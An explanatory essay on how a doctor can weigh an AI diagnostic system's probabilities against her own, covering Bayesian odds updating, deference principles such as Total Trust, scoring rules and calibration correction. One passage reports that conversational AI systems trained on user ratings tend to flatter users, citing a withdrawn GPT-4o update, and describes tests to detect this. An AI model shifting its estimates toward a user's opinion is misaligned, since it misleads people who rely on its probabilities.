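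The proof also depends on the common prior. Suppose the developers trained the AI at a hospital where only one scanned patient in ten has pneumonia, and its figures assume that rate. Its estimate of 0.30 is then a rise from 0.10, or from odds of 1/9 to 3/7, so its reading of the scan implies a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9, in favour of pneumonia. If the doctor trusts the AI to read scans but thinks its starting point is wrong for her patients, she can multiply her own odds of 4 by this ratio. That gives odds of about 15.4, so her credence should rise from 0.80 to 0.94, even though the AI's estimate is lower than hers.

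This works only if pneumonia looks much the same on scans from the two hospitals. Unlike Information Deference, it doesn't follow from the rules of Bayesian updating alone, because the doctor has to decide to trust the AI about one thing but not another.

### What a report of 0.30 means for this patient

In the earlier case, the AI and the doctor both start from a base rate of one half, and the AI has not seen the history. If the history and the scan are independent given the diagnosis, multiplying the AI's odds of 3/7 by the history's likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12/7, which is the same probability of 0.63 as before.

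The multiplication is this simple only because the prior odds are 1. The general formula is

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\text{doctor's odds} \times \text{AI's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The doctor divides by the prior odds because her estimate and the AI's both already include the base rate. This division matters a great deal when the disease is rare. Suppose one patient in ten at a clinic has pneumonia, and the doctor estimates a probability of 0.31 from the history while the AI estimates 0.30 from the scan. If she multiplies their odds and forgets to divide, she gets 0.16. The right answer is again 0.63, which is higher than either estimate because each had separate evidence that raised the odds about fourfold. No average of the two estimates could reach 0.63, and a fixed weighted average fails more generally.

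Now suppose the AI had both the history and the scan when it reported 0.30. Information Deference applies, so the doctor should adopt 0.30. The scan must have been much stronger evidence than in the case where the AI had only the scan, since it brought the odds down from 4 to 3/7. Its likelihood ratio was 3/28, or 0.11, compared with 0.43 in the earlier case. If the doctor multiplied by 4 here, she would count the history twice and end up at 0.63 instead of 0.30.

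The overlap is often partial. Suppose the history's ratio of 4 comes from a fever with a ratio of 1.6 and a cough with a ratio of 2.5, independent of each other given the diagnosis, and the AI receives the patient's temperature but nothing about the cough. The doctor should then multiply the AI's odds by only 2.5, which gives odds of 0.52. If fever and cough tend to occur together in ill patients, or in healthy ones, she needs the ratio for a cough among patients who have a fever.

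A list of the AI's inputs may not reveal all the evidence it used, because a scan may contain part of the history. For example, an AI can pick up on signs that a scan was taken with a portable machine, which suggest that the patient was too ill to go to the X-ray department. If the doctor looks at the scan before settling on a credence, she may no longer be able to tell how much of her 0.80 comes from the history, so it helps to write down her credence before looking.

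Sometimes she won't be able to find out. If she thinks it equally likely that the AI did and did not see the history, she should average the two answers:

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.63 = 0.47$$

Lewis treats uncertainty about a chance in the same way. If someone has 27% credence that a coin's chance of landing heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, their credence in heads should be 62%.

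The even split holds only if the AI is equally likely to report 0.30 whether or not it saw the history, and it may well not be. An AI that sees only the scan reports 0.30 for 38 of the 250 patients with this history, or about 15%. An AI that also saw the history would need an unusually clear scan to go that low. Suppose it would do so a quarter as often. Then, given the report, the AI is four times as likely not to have seen the history as to have seen it, and the average becomes 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.57.

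Even a correct average can be a poor basis for a decision. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.50, a doctor whose averaged estimate is 0.47 doesn't treat. If she had asked the supplier whether the AI reads the notes, her estimate would have moved to either 0.63 or 0.30, and at 0.63 she would have treated the patient. When an email is enough to find out, she should send it before she does any arithmetic.

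### Telling the AI what you know

If the AI can accept the history, the doctor can supply it and ask again. The AI's evidence then includes hers, so under Information Deference she should adopt the new estimate, provided the AI is good at weighing both histories and scans. In the example, an AI that updated correctly would raise its estimate from 0.30 to 0.63.

The most common mistake here is to count the history twice. A doctor who gets 0.63 back may still feel that the history points to pneumonia and raise the figure again. Multiplying the odds by 4 a second time would raise her estimate to 0.87.

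What she types also matters. "The history strongly suggests pneumonia" is a conclusion, and the AI cannot check how much evidence is behind it. A list of facts is better, but she has to choose which facts to include, and she is more likely to remember the cough than the normal appetite. If the AI treats her list as a fair sample of what she knows, its estimate will move too far toward hers, even if it has no tendency to please her.

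Many conversational AI systems have such a tendency. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too agreeable. So the fault can reach a very widely used product, but this episode doesn't show how far a user's opinion moves a model's probabilities. Later models may also behave differently, so a hospital would have to test the system it uses.

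Some tests based on Bayes' theorem don't require knowing the true diagnosis. The hospital could give the AI the same facts several times, adding in one version that the doctor suspects pneumonia and in another that she doubts it. Both versions should state that her opinion rests only on the facts listed, because an opinion based on something the AI hasn't seen is evidence and may legitimately change its estimate. If the AI already weighs the listed facts at least as well as she does, its estimate should then hardly change.

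Another test uses the averaging property of Reflection. Across a random sample of patients, the AI's average probability should be about the same before and after it receives their histories. Some probabilities will rise and others will fall, as the doctor's own would rise to 0.80 for a quarter of her patients and fall to 0.40 for the rest. If the average climbs whenever users supply their notes, the AI is not updating properly. This test won't catch every fault, since an AI that ignored the histories would pass it.

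To catch that one, the hospital can check the size of each change. If the history and the scan are independent given the diagnosis, a history with a likelihood ratio of 4 should multiply the AI's odds by 4, whatever figure it started from. An AI fails this test if it stays at 0.30 after reading the history or jumps to the doctor's 0.80. It should also reach the same final answer whether it gets the scan or the history first.

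### Asking for a conditional probability

The doctor could instead ask what probability the AI would give *if* the patient had a history like this one. An AI that updates by conditioning would give the same probability after being told the history, and this is the probability that the principle for analyst experts requires.

Roussos complains that the usual Bayesian treatment of deference arbitrarily favours reports of unconditional probabilities. That treatment also requires you to have a prior credence for every number that any expert might report on any subject. His example is a weather app that gives London a 30% chance of being hit by a hurricane on Thursday. You had never considered the possibility, so it is implausible that you had a prior for it, let alone for the app reporting exactly 30%. He proposes treating an expert's report as a direct constraint on your new credences, which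 works as easily for conditional probabilities as for unconditional ones. This seems right for the hurricane, since you have almost no evidence of your own to add. The doctor does have evidence to add, so she should take the conditional probability as her constraint.

Asking this way lets her hide which case is real and which answer she hopes for, because she asks for the probability both with this history and without it. She can also check the two answers against the AI's original report of 0.30. Of the 200 patients whose scans get a 0.30, 38 have the history, and 24 of those have pneumonia. Of the 162 without the history, 36 have pneumonia. A coherent AI would therefore answer 0.63 with the history and 0.22 without it. Weighted by how common each case is in this group (19% and 81%), these average 0.30. Answers of 0.63 and 0.35 would contradict the AI's original report, because 0.30 has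 to lie between the two answers.

Numbers that pass that check may still be inaccurate. A language model may produce coherent figures that have little to do with what the scan shows. You can't put the question to an image classifier, because it has no input for a supposition about the patient's cough.

### Updating the AI's number yourself

With an image classifier, the doctor has to apply the history's likelihood ratio herself, as in the original example. The classifier's estimate can't shift toward her opinion, because it never receives it. But the accuracy of her result depends on her ratio. If she uses 4 when the history's true ratio is 2, she gets 0.63 instead of 0.46. If she uses 4 when the true ratio is 8, she gets 0.63 instead of 0.77.

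She also has to be right about independence, which can fail for medical reasons. Severe pneumonia may produce both a striking history and an obvious scan, so that ill patients with this history seldom get a report as low as 0.30. Suppose only 16 of the 200 ill patients with the history get one, instead of 24, while 14 of the 50 healthy patients still do. The right credence is then 16 out of 30, or 0.53. To learn this, the doctor or her hospital would need patient records containing both the history and the AI's report. With enough of those, she could get the credence directly from the counts, without multiplying anything.

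Unlike the other methods, her own updating lets her use evidence she can't put into words. An experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks ill without being able to tell the AI what she has noticed, but she can still keep a record of when she has that impression. If it occurs with 30% of her patients who turn out to have pneumonia and 15% of those who don't, its likelihood ratio is 2. She could therefore give a suitable AI the written history, get a probability of 0.63, and then double the odds to reach 0.77. Doubling the odds is sound only if her impression is independent, given the diagnosis, of everything she has already told the AI. If the patient looks ill because he is coughing, and the history mentions the cough, she would be counting the cough twice.

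## Judging whether the AI's probabilities are better than yours

All of these methods start from the AI's estimate, so the doctor needs a way to judge whether its probabilities are better than her own. One test, Reflection, is whether her own credence would be x if the AI reported x. This test is too strict, and the best-known revision of it is too lenient. Testing for a condition between the two is equivalent to asking whether she expects better results from acting on the AI's probabilities or on her own.

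### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Suppose a hospital has two AIs, A and B, that give probabilities about patients and about each other. A doctor wants to defer to the more accurate one, the expert, but doesn't know which it is. If A is the expert, it gives a probability of 0.7 that A is the expert. If B is the expert, it gives a probability of 0.4 that A is the expert and 0.6 that B is. Either way the expert is modest, meaning that it isn't certain that its opinions are the ones to defer to.

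Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, use the same figures to show why nobody can satisfy Reflection towards an expert who may be modest:

1. Suppose that A is the expert.
2. On that supposition, the doctor's credence that A is the expert has to be 1, because any claim has probability 1 on the supposition that it is true.
3. Reflection tells her to match the expert's credences. The expert is A, and A's credence that A is the expert is 0.7.
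4. Her credence can't be both 1 and 0.7.

Any figure below 1 gives the same contradiction. Reflection therefore lets her defer only if she is sure that the expert is certain of its own standing. This would rule out deferring to an AI that assigns some probability to another being better.

Modesty in this sense is different from uncertainty about the patient, so an AI that gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55 may or may not be modest. An image classifier has no credences about its own standing, so the problem arises mainly for language models and people.

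Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously has to be modest. Suppose you and an equally able colleague have the same evidence, and she is less confident than you are. If you were certain that you had read the evidence correctly, you would conclude that she had misread it, and you would learn nothing from her opinion. Most people think you should become less confident, and that makes sense only if you already had some doubt about your own reading.

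Dorst also explains that Reflection goes wrong because supposing what the expert's credence is can give you evidence that the expert lacks. For example, Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think the expert is equally likely to be her or you. Suppose that the expert has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires yours to be 0.5 too. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should fall to 0.

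### An expert that is always wrong

Lewis had met the same problem with chance. On some theories, today's chances depend partly on what happens later, so they can give some probability to a future in which today's chances would have been different. The repair that he and others proposed, New Reflection, adds the missing evidence. On the supposition that the expert's credences are P, you should adopt the credences that P would become after learning that P is the expert's:

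$$Cr(H \mid \text{the expert's credences are } P) = P(H \mid \text{the expert's credences are } P)$$

This removes the contradiction. If A learned that it was the expert, its credence in that claim would rise from 0.7 to 1, which the doctor's credence must also be. The rule resembles the one for analyst experts, since the doctor again asks what credence the expert would have if it had her evidence.

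Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires New Reflection, but they show that it isn't enough. In a version of the example with different figures, the doctor starts at 0.5 on the claim that A is the expert. If A is the expert, A gives that claim only 0.2, and if B is the expert, B gives it 0.8. Whichever AI is the expert puts 80% on the wrong answer, and the doctor knows this. New Reflection still holds, because either AI would become certain of the truth on learning that it was the expert, and so would she.

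If someone offers her an even-money bet on which AI is better and she lets the expert choose the side, she is sure to lose, so she would do better to toss a coin. Checking the averaging property of Reflection doesn't reveal the fault either, because the expert's credence averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as her own.

If she can see the expert's number before betting, she can bet the other way and win every time. A reliably mistaken adviser is therefore excellent evidence, even though nobody should let it decide. New Reflection doesn't specify when you would accept an adviser's probabilities as they stand, which a theory of deference has to do.

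### Total Trust

Total Trust replaces "exactly x" with "at least t". For every quantity X and every number t, on the supposition that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t:

$$E_{you}(X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \ge t) \ge t$$

The quantity can be anything with a numerical value, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. A claim counts as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so an estimate of it is a credence. If the doctor totally trusts the AI, then supposing the AI's probability of pneumonia is at least 0.7, her probability is also at least 0.7. If the condition holds for all quantities, the matching rule for "at most" follows.

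Modest experts can pass this test. Suppose that if A is the expert, it gives the claim "A is the expert" a credence of 0.9, and if B is the expert, it gives that claim 0.2. Given that the expert's credence in the claim is at least 0.9, the expert must be A, so the doctor's credence in the claim is 1. This is at least 0.9, as the test requires, although it doesn't equal 0.9. The expert that is always wrong fails the test. Given that its credence in "A is the expert" is at least 0.8, the expert must be B, so the doctor's credence in that claim is 0.

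Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions:

- **Decisions.** Whatever choice you face, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle it as by choosing on your present ones. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.
- **Accuracy.** You expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your present ones on every proper scoring rule. (The rules here have to cover estimates of any quantity, as well as credences in claims.)

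They also say that a modest expert can deserve trust only if each of its possible opinions is a weighted average of the other opinions it might have and the opinion it would have on learning that it is the expert. If A and B are the only possibilities, A's credence that A is the expert must lie between B's credence that A is the expert and 1. This condition holds when A's credence is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, but fails in the always-wrong case, where A's is 0.2 and B's is 0.8.

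### A forecaster who is better than you at every price

Few experts deserve trust about everything. *Local Trust*, an essay explaining these results, applies the condition to a single question with the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. Over 1,500 days, its figures come to the following:

| Alice's report | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
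| 0.25 | 600 | 150 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.00 |

It rains on 600 of the 1,500 days, so your credence in rain is 0.40 before you hear from Alice. You can't match her reports exactly, because it rains on only 70% of the days when she reports 0.75. But you totally trust her about rain. On the 600 days when she reports at least 0.75, it rains on 450, which is exactly 75%. The condition holds by a wider margin at the other thresholds. For example, it rains on 17% of the 900 days when she reports at most 0.25.

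Now suppose that every day someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. You could decide whether to buy it on your own credence of 0.40, let Alice's probabilities decide, or hear her report, update on it and then decide. Your total profit over the 1,500 days depends on the price of the ticket:

| Price | Your credence of 0.40 | Alice's probabilities | Your updated credence |
|---|---|---|---|
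| $30 | $15,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| $50 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $72 | $0 | $1,800 | $2,800 |
| $80 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

You do better with Alice's probabilities than with your 0.40 at all four prices, and there is no price at which you do worse. At $72, you do even better by updating on her reports. Her report of 0.75 favours buying, but the ticket is worth only $70 when she gives it, so you lose $1,000 over those 500 days if you adopt her probabilities. The expected Brier scores give the same ranking: 0.240 if you stay at 0.40, 0.146 if you adopt her reports and 0.145 if you update on them.

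So you can improve on an adviser's estimate even if the adviser is better than you on every decision about a question. Here you make a small correction, because you know something about Alice's reports that she doesn't take into account.

This can happen even if Alice isn't modest. If an expert is certain of its own standing and you trust it about everything, Total Trust and Reflection coincide. But trusting Alice about everything includes trusting her about her own reports. Suppose the seller refunds the $72 ticket unless she reports 0.75. When she does report 0.75, the ticket is a bargain by her probabilities but loses $2 on average by yours. You would want to decide for yourself whether to buy it, so you trust her about rain but not about how often her forecasts come true.

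### Why the test of decisions and the test of accuracy agree

Suppose a ticket costs t dollars and pays $1 if a claim is true. The expert's probabilities favour buying it when the expert's credence in the claim is at least t. Following them does at least as well as never buying if, when the expert's credence is at least t, the claim is true at least a fraction t of the time. Following them does at least as well as always buying if, when the expert's credence is below t, the claim is true at most a fraction t of the time, since the skipped tickets would then have made no overall profit. These two conditions are the "at least" and "at most" halves of Total Trust for a single claim.

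A choice with more options breaks down into several such tickets. Suppose a doctor can send a patient home, prescribe tablets or admit him to hospital, and her best choice depends only on how likely he is to have pneumonia. She switches from sending him home to prescribing tablets at one probability, and from tablets to hospital at a higher one. If using the AI's probabilities is at least as good for her as using her own at both thresholds, it is at least as good for the whole decision.

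Proper scores can be broken down by ticket price in the same way. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to argue that the right score for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. The Brier score weights every ticket price between $0 and $1 equally. It equals twice the average loss on those tickets, compared with the choices of someone who knew the outcome. Other proper scores weight some prices more than others. An adviser who does at least as well as you at every price therefore does at least as well on every proper score, but one who does worse at a few prices can still have the better Brier score.

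A sharp but overconfident AI can have a better Brier score than the doctor and still lead her to worse decisions. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, and the AI reports 0.99 for half of them, of whom 90% are ill, and 0.01 for the rest, of whom 10% are ill. Its Brier score is 0.098, far better than the 0.25 that the doctor would get from the base rate. Suppose also that wrongly withholding antibiotics does 19 times as much harm as rightly withholding them does good, so she should withhold them only when the probability of pneumonia is below 0.05. If she used the AI's probabilities, she would withhold antibiotics from 500 out of 1,000 patients. That would do 450 units of good and 950 of harm, so treating everyone would be better.

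If the same AI reported 0.9999 and 0.0001 instead, it would rank differently against the base rate under two proper scores. Its Brier score would still be about 0.10, better than the base rate's. But its logarithmic score, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, would be 0.92, worse than the base rate's 0.69.

The timid forecaster who reports 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9, and 0.4 when it is 0.1, passes Total Trust because the true figure is always more extreme than the report. Total Trust is much stricter about overconfidence than underconfidence. Alice passes despite her overconfidence at 0.75 only because she is always right when she reports 1.

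Judging the AI on one claim at a time can also miss something. In *Evidence*, Dorst had proposed a version of the principle limited to claims, including claims conditional on other claims, and conjectured that this would be enough to guarantee better decisions. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, two of his co-authors on the later paper, used a computer to find a counterexample. Put in medical terms, a patient has one of three diseases, and a drug helps with only one of them:

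| Disease | Doctor's credence | AI's credences in diseases 1, 2 and 3 if the patient has it | Benefit of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 |

By the AI's credences, the drug has an expected benefit of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the disease, so the AI recommends it for everyone. By the doctor's credences, the expected benefit is −0.26. The recommendation can't change her mind, because she knew the AI would make it whatever the disease. But for any single claim, such as "the patient has disease 1 or 2", she defers to the AI as the narrower principle requires. She disagrees with it only about the drug's average effect, which depends on all three diseases.

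### Worse than you and still worth hearing

The original doctor's case is the reverse of Alice's. Her AI gives a probability of 0.30 to a fifth of all patients. Suppose it gives 0.55 to the rest and is calibrated at both figures. After reading the history, the doctor has a credence of 0.80. Of every 250 patients with this history, 38 get a 0.30, and as before 63% of them are ill. The other 212 get a 0.55, and 83% of them are ill. Her expected Brier score for these patients is 0.160 if she stays at 0.80 and 0.238 if she adopts the AI's reports, so she no longer trusts it in the relevant sense. Its reports still help her a little, because combining each one with the history improves her score to 0.155.

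She could have predicted the failure without any scores, because the AI's estimates never exceed 0.55 and hers is already 0.80. Under Total Trust, your credences have to be a weighted average of the credences that the expert might have. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) gives an example with three scientists and three possibilities. Each scientist gives 0.8 to a different possibility and 0.1 to each of the others, so the most accurate scientist is the one who favours the true possibility. You can totally trust that scientist, whoever it is, if and only if your own credences are a weighted average of the three scientists' credences. If you already give one possibility 0.9, you can't, because none of the scientists gives any possibility more than 0.8.

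In both examples, the person who hears the report and updates on it does best. Molinari discusses a theorem by I. J. Good that explains why. Someone who updates by conditioning never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. So if the doctor can read the AI's report for free, she should, whether or not she trusts the AI. Total Trust is more useful when she can't combine the report with what she knows and has to choose between the AI's probabilities and her own. This might happen because the AI acts before she sees its number, or because she doesn't know what likelihood ratio to give the history.

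However, Good's theorem is about what the doctor expects according to her own credences. If she badly misjudges how much weight the history deserves, she could do worse by combining the two figures than by adopting the AI's.

### Questions to ask of an AI

To apply this to an AI, the doctor could ask:

1. **Which claims does its record cover?** *Local Trust* gives the example of the US National Weather Service, whose forecasts you should use for rain but probably not for Nvidia's share price in ten years. An AI that reads chest scans well may know nothing about whether a patient will take his tablets.
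2. **What will I know when I use it?** The comparison has to be with the credence she would otherwise act on. A trial that pits the AI against doctors who haven't read the histories can't tell her whether it beats doctors who have.
3. **How does it do at the thresholds where my decision changes?** If she withholds antibiotics below 0.05, fewer than 5% of the patients with reports below 0.05 should have pneumonia, and more than 5% of the rest should. It may not matter to her how the AI does at 0.72.
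4. **Does my decision depend on several possibilities at once?** If so, she should compare the results of the treatments that the AI's probabilities favour with the results of the treatments she would have chosen, as in the case of the three diseases.
5. **What would my credence be once I saw its number?** If it would always equal the number, she has nothing to add. If it would be 0.70 after a report of 0.75, or 0.63 after a report of 0.30, she does.

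The theorem about decisions also assumes that the AI's probabilities are used to serve her aims. This is easy to arrange if the AI only reports a number and she sets the threshold for acting on it. But if the supplier sets a high threshold to reduce alarms, the system may miss patients she would have wanted to treat, however good its probabilities are.

### Objections and imprecise credences

The main weakness of Total Trust as a guide is that it describes only how your opinions fit together. Whether you trust Alice depends on how you would respond to her reports, and you could be wrong about her. Someone who overrates a poor forecaster can satisfy every condition in the theorem. The doctor therefore still needs evidence about the AI's performance, and she can use the theorem to decide which evidence to look for.

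The condition may also seem too demanding, since an AI fails it by doing worse than you at a single price, even one that nobody will ever offer. A doctor who uses only two or three thresholds can reasonably ignore the others, but a supplier of an AI to many hospitals can't easily do so, because it doesn't know which decisions they will make.

Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an adviser to be more accurate than you doesn't imply that you should prefer its decisions. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which the adviser has the better expected Brier score on every claim but satisfies neither New Reflection nor Total Trust. They take this as some support for allowing many measures, since it is natural to think that we prefer an expert's decisions because we expect the expert to be more accurate. The example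 of the overconfident AI makes their point persuasive, since patients went without antibiotics even though the AI had a good Brier score.

The proofs cover only cases with finitely many possibilities, which is enough for a doctor who receives probabilities rounded to two decimal places. For trust limited to one question, Dorst and colleagues prove the equivalence with accuracy but only conjecture the equivalence with decisions. The argument from tickets proves the equivalence with decisions for a single yes-or-no claim.

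In the philosophy of chance, trust principles are more controversial. *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (Levinstein 2023) defends one that allows chances to be modest and is stronger than the chance version of New Reflection. But *Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer) argues that such principles conflict with Humean Supervenience, the view that facts about laws and chances depend entirely on more basic facts about what the world contains. That conflict is about what chance is, so it gives the doctor no reason to drop the principle for AI systems.

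This all assumes that the doctor and the AI each have a precise credence. She may feel able to say only that the probability of pneumonia is between 0.7 and 0.9, and an AI could also report a range. Philosophers model such imprecise credences as sets of probabilities. A puzzle by White shows that a rule telling you to match an expert's range exactly would fail even if the expert were your own future self.

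Jack knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea, so your credence in it covers everything between 0 and 1. He takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The writing hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now covers everything between 0 and 1. The same happens if the negation faces up. Since you know this in advance, the matching rule would make you give up your 0.5 before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair.

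Molinari proposes matching the expert's preferences instead. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.50 and the AI reports a range of 0.2 to 0.4, so every probability in its range favours not treating. Under Strong Total Trust, on the supposition that the AI's whole range favours not treating, the doctor's whole range should too. Weak Total Trust only rules out her whole range favouring treatment on that supposition. If the AI's range were 0.4 to 0.6, it would express no definite preference about this decision, and neither principle would apply.

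Both principles let you defer to modest experts and to your own better-informed future self. But Molinari's results cover only choices between two options, so they don't apply to a doctor choosing between sending a patient home, prescribing tablets and admitting him. Good's theorem also fails for imprecise credences. Under the decision rules Molinari considers, a person with imprecise credences may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence, so a doctor whose probabilities are ranges has no guarantee that she can expect to do at least as well by looking at the AI's report as by ignoring it.

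## Checking and correcting the AI's calibration

The doctor needs a record of the AI's past estimates and their outcomes to find out how well it does at her thresholds. She can also use this record to correct its estimates. Suppose the AI has given a probability of 0.9 to 200 past claims, and 156 of them (78%) turned out to be true. She should then read its next 0.9 as about 0.78.

The correction can change what she does. If she skips a further test only above 0.85, she would skip it at the reported 0.9 but not at the corrected 0.78. The correction also affects her probability after she adds her own evidence. With prior odds of 1 and a patient history with a likelihood ratio of 4, she would reach 0.97 using the reported figure but reaches 0.93 using the corrected one, so the chance that the patient is healthy is 6.6% instead of 2.7%.

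### How many past claims are enough?

Even with 200 claims, 78% is only an estimate. If the doctor began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she would now be 95% sure that the true rate lies between 0.72 and 0.83. With 20 claims, of which 16 came true, the range would be 0.58 to 0.92. That range includes 0.9, so the AI may be well calibrated at this level. If claims it rated at 0.9 came true 90% of the time, there would still be about a 13% chance that 16 or fewer out of 20 came true. The chance of a result at least as low as 78% in 200 claims would be less than one in a million.

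For a single new claim, she needs only the average of the possible rates. If k of n past claims came true, that average is (k + 1)/(n + 2) under her starting assumption, or 0.78 for the long record and 0.77 for the short one. Her starting opinion matters much more with the short record. Suppose she has good reason to think the AI is calibrated, and gives that reason as much weight as 20 extra claims of which 18 came true. Her estimate is then 174/220, or 0.79, with the long record and 34/40, or 0.85, with the short one. So after 20 claims, two sensible doctors with different starting opinions could read the same 0.9 as 0.77 and 0.85.

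Exact repeats are also rare, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes, so she has to group similar reports, such as everything from 0.85 to 0.95. Researchers usually summarise the result as the expected calibration error. This is the average gap, ignoring sign, between each group's average report and the share of its claims that came true, with larger groups given more weight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that this figure depends on the choice of groups and is statistically biased. Small groups are one cause of the bias. Even if an AI's 0.9s come true 90% of the time in the long run, groups of 20 will show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance.

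### Correcting the whole scale

Correcting each group separately wastes data, because an AI that is overconfident at 0.9 is probably overconfident at 0.8 too. One alternative is to fit a single line to the whole record, in log-odds:

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = a \times \text{reported log-odds} + b$$

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) uses this model to describe errors in people's probabilities. If *a* is below 1, the reports are too extreme, and the correction pulls them towards 0.5. The second number, *b*, moves every report in the same direction, which helps correct a forecaster who consistently overestimates the probability of pneumonia.

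Temperature scaling sets *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1.74 turns 0.99 into 0.93, 0.9 into 0.78, 0.6 into 0.56 and 0.30 into 0.38, and it leaves 0.5 unchanged. If the doctor's AI had needed this correction, its 0.30 for the scan would have meant 0.38, and adding the history would have taken her to 0.71 instead of 0.63. A timid forecaster needs a temperature below 1, which would be about 0.18 for the one whose 0.6 meant 0.9.

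To choose *a* and *b*, she picks the values that give the best average score on past claims under a proper scoring rule. She should then test them on other past claims, because a correction always looks good on the data that produced it. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, lists temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and notes that all three need such held-out data. Platt scaling fits both *a* and *b*. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report never means a lower probability, so it can follow a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

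The doctor can apply the same correction to herself. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. Before they saw any AI output, their average *a* was about 0.28, so when a typical novice gave a probability of 0.9, the calibrated probability was roughly two in three. According to the paper, estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments.

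No correction can separate cases to which the AI gives the same number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If such a model is right 70% of the time, the correction turns almost every report into about 0.70, which is little more useful than the base rate.

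### Which past cases to count

The 78% is an average over 200 claims, and the new claim may belong to a group with a different rate. Suppose 60 of the 200 patients were children, of whom 36 had the disease, and 140 were adults, of whom 120 had it. An estimate of 0.9 then corresponds to a rate of 0.60 for children and 0.86 for adults. With only 60 children, their true rate could be from about 0.47 to 0.71, but even the top of that range is below 0.78.

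Nalisnick and colleagues connect this choice of group to philosophers' reference class problem. Narrower groups resemble the new patient more closely but contain fewer outcomes. There is no formula for how narrow the group should be, but the doctor can start with divisions she has some medical reason to expect will matter.

### Calibration relative to the user's confidence

The most useful way to divide the claims may depend on information the AI doesn't have, such as the user's own confidence. Suppose that claims to which the AI gives 0.6 come true 60% of the time overall, but 80% of the time for the half she is confident about and 40% for the half she doubts. If she adopts the AI's 0.6 and acts whenever the probability is above 0.5, she acts on every claim and makes the right choice about 60 times in 100. If she acts only when she is confident, she makes the right choice about 70 times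 in 100. A correction that uses only the AI's reports can't detect this difference between the groups, because the AI is perfectly calibrated at 0.6 overall.

Average calibration can also hide reports that run the wrong way, as in this invented record:

| AI's report | True when user is confident | True when user is doubtful | True overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 360 of 450 (80%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
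| 0.7 | 600 of 800 (75%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |

The AI's reports of 0.6 and 0.7 are both calibrated, but a claim is less likely to be true at 0.7 than at 0.6, both when the user is confident in it and when she doubts it. The overall share of true claims is higher at 0.7 only because she is confident about a larger share of the claims there. If acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.35, she should act on a claim she doubts when the AI reports 0.6, but not when it reports 0.7.

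Few people would discover that policy, since it means acting on the lower figure but not on the higher one. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many such cases. In each, the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sound guide on average, but no policy that favours acting more as either confidence rises can match the best one. Someone with the full table could read off the right cell, but the theorem is about people who know only that the AI is calibrated and sensibly take a higher number as a stronger reason to act.

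They therefore require the AI to be aligned with the user's confidence. Let *h* be her confidence before she sees the AI's figure, and *b* the figure itself. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{true} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The chance that the claim is true must never fall when the decision-maker's confidence or the AI's rises. If this holds, she can make the best decisions by setting a threshold for each level of her own confidence and acting when the AI's figure is above it.

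Calibrating the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence guarantees alignment. This is a form of multicalibration, which means calibration within every group in a chosen set. In the example of the 0.6s, the system would first ask how confident she is, then show 0.80 if she is confident and 0.40 if she is doubtful. She should use that number without adjusting it, because it already includes her opinion.

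Calibrating the AI for each combination of report group and confidence level takes a lot of data. Five groups and three levels make 15 combinations, so collecting 200 outcomes for each requires 3,000 outcomes. In one of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's guarantees, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many cases. Confidence levels that rarely occur require especially large datasets.

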